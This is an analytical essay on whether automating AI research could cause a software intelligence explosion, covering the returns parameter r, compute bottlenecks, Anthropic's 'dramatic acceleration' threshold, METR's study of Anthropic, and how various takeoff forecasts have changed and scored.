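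In the table, the first doubling of software quality takes four months and λ is 1. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 19 months | 8.2 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.25 | 3.5 months | 1.1 months | 1.9 years |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 5 days | 1.1 years |

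Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. With r at 1.25, the formula reaches infinity after 31 months, so some physical or practical limit would have to stop the growth first. With r at 0.8, progress slows every year even though AI does all the research. Noisy data could easily hide the difference early on, when the second doubling takes 3.5 months in the first case and 4.8 in the second.

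In another part of the 2021 debate, Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that feedback does not work this way, giving the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last and grows without limit if it is 1.001 times the size. He is right that a small difference around 1 decides the long-run outcome, but a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If r were 1.001 in the example above, the doubling time would take more than two centuries to fall from four months to two. A sudden takeoff requires either an r well above 1 or extremely short first doublings.

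The condition also assumes that AI does all the essential research. As long as people still have to choose the projects or check the results, their work limits total research output, as it does in software firms. A company's research could therefore speed up as it automates more tasks, even if r is below 1, and then slow down when no tasks are left to automate.

### Is r above 1?

When growth is steady, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of the technology. So r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, and we can estimate it from past data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* does this, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. It finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1. In that case, the first systems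 that fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without extra chips.

Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, names the fixed amount of computing power as one of two major obstacles. In the past, companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. If the chips produced part of the progress, crediting it all to the researchers overestimates r.

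To illustrate the size of this error, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate that software efficiency grows about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Suppose that each year the number of researchers doubles and compute for experiments grows 5×. The second column attributes all of the efficiency growth to researchers. The third attributes half to them, then assumes that compute stops growing and only AI labour increases.

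| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r with all credit to researchers | r with half the credit to compute, which then stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 50× | 5.6 | 1.7 |

On the best guess for software, whether growth explodes or stays steady depends on compute. In the third column, the interval for software efficiency alone is wide enough to put r above or below 1. In the second, r never falls below 1, but that column assumes that compute contributes nothing. These data are too uncertain to say confidently whether r is above or below 1.

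Some critics think even the third column is too generous, because it assumes AI labour can replace compute without limit. If every new idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Supporters answer that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that better researchers waste fewer experiments. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some important innovations show their full value only in large models, so small experiments would miss it.

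METR's staff looked for such limits at Anthropic and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, according to The Indian Express. This evidence is relevant, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic's supply of compute is also still growing, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if compute were fixed.

### Anthropic's threshold for a break

The AI company Anthropic defines a break in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. The policy recommends stricter safeguards across the industry once AI can automate AI research. Anthropic will consider that point reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

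Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise have predicted, and also at double the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that automating research caused much of the doubling, such that the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration. A doubling caused by more staff or more chips would not count. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April after readers questioned the wording.

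According to a footnote, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If compute and algorithms each normally improve 3× a year, effective compute grows 9× a year, so doubling the rate would make it grow 81× a year, not 18×.

This test requires a change in slope and a cause for it. Its strengths are that it compares progress with the fastest earlier period, which guards against choosing a slow one, and that it fixes the size of the change in advance. But the new rate, unlike the old one, does not have to last for three generations, so one unusually large training run could produce a jump in level that looks like a doubling for a year. The test for the cause is also weak, because automation only has to be a plausible explanation. This makes sense for a safety rule, where a missed warning may do more harm than a false alarm, but a historian would need stronger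 evidence.

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) judged that the company had already met it. She based this on the two main findings of METR's study of Anthropic, that progress had roughly doubled and that AI had a large share in this. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

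On the published numbers, Anthropic is very close to the threshold but not clearly past it. Doubling its old trend on the capabilities index would mean gaining 27.2 points a year. METR's central estimate implies 25.8, with an interval that easily includes a doubling. But if the fastest earlier stretch was 18 points a year, the threshold would be 36, far above the estimate. Cotra's judgement therefore depends partly on trusting evidence that METR saw and the public did not. Sam McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

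### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra also works out what a doubling would imply for Anthropic's staff. Training compute did not speed up, so all the extra progress has to come from better software. In the policy's example, compute still grows 3×, so algorithms must improve 27× instead of 3×. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, software progress must be three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times as fast.

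If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, making progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Because of diminishing returns, AI's help also has to keep growing to maintain the new rate. Cotra roughly estimates that labour has to increase 10×, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

This is close to the 12× that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls, but far above Kwa's estimate of 2.8× from code output. Either the code figures leave out most of the benefit, or progress attributable to AI has less than doubled, or compute for experiments contributed more than Cotra assumes.

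### A forecast that bends upward

The best-known forecasts of a takeoff come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then its own development during 2027. The group's later forecasting model at first relied on METR's time horizons and allowed for them to grow faster than exponentially.

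To see the effect of that assumption, suppose an AI can do four-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and must handle tasks that take one working year before it can replace software engineers. Its time horizon must double nine times. If every doubling takes four months, this takes three years. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about two years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The argument for faster doublings is that a worker who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one.

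Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge two "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how far the trend bends upward, and the choice can change the forecast enormously. Several curves fit METR's data about equally well, so the data cannot settle the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder to measure.

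In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have been. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's report on Anthropic changed their forecast more than any other evidence.

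Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7× | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in choosing good experiments, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's help to researchers per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
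| Staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods draw on data from the same company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The first method also keeps only the model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7× by November. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the matching runs are the most extreme futures the model can produce. If the model was wrong about something basic, those runs may be right about November for the wrong reasons.

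### Why other forecasters disagree

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved his forecast earlier. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will equal the best human AI researchers in about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how quickly AI went from struggling with research mathematics to solving famous problems. This is good evidence that models can gain an ability quickly once they pass some level. It is less clear that AI research will follow the same pattern, because a computer can check a proof in minutes, while testing a new training method may take weeks and many chips.

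The AI researcher Ege Erdil remains more cautious. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long argued that research needs more than additional researchers, and that a shortage of compute for experiments in particular can hold it back. On that view, METR's finding is compatible with a large but temporary gain.

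A panel organised by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

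This milestone is easier than the AI Futures Project's, which requires AI to be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, so the wording does not explain the difference of about two decades. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, but someone who expects institutions and physical limits to set the pace would have little reason to move the date by twenty years because of one company's research speed.

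Arvind Narayanan holds roughly that view. According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra asked him to imagine AI systems running teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money inside the leading companies, and he replied that this would substantially change his views. His test is how much authority people give to AI, which test scores do not measure but an outsider with enough access could check.

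### How have the forecasts scored?

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions to be graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had predicted for 2025 moved at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They graded their own work, but they published every prediction and result.

The errors went in both directions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They had predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated the year-end score on the same test, at 88% instead of 81%, and underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

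The accuracy of the group's time horizon forecast depends on which curve is used. Progress ran at 1.04 times the speed predicted by a central run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the speed predicted by a steeper curve, which the group had published in a graph containing an error. A plain exponential based on METR's original seven-month doubling time was too slow, predicting less than half of Claude Opus 4.5's actual horizon.

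Kokotajlo's predictions moved later and then earlier within a year. At the end of 2025, after progress proved slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, his group pushed its dates back, and its updated model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then brought his median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strength of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole team thought 2027 likely.

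Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, and these revisions moved dates both earlier and later. They also show that a few months of data do little to narrow a forecast that depends on r or on an upward bend. Other specialists missed the change too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

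At METR's central estimate of the speed-up, Greenblatt's forecast and the AI Futures model's forecast were both far too low. But if the true speed-up is 1.3 times, the bottom of the range given by METR's staff, and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, then AI has made progress about 1.24 times as fast, which is within Greenblatt's range.
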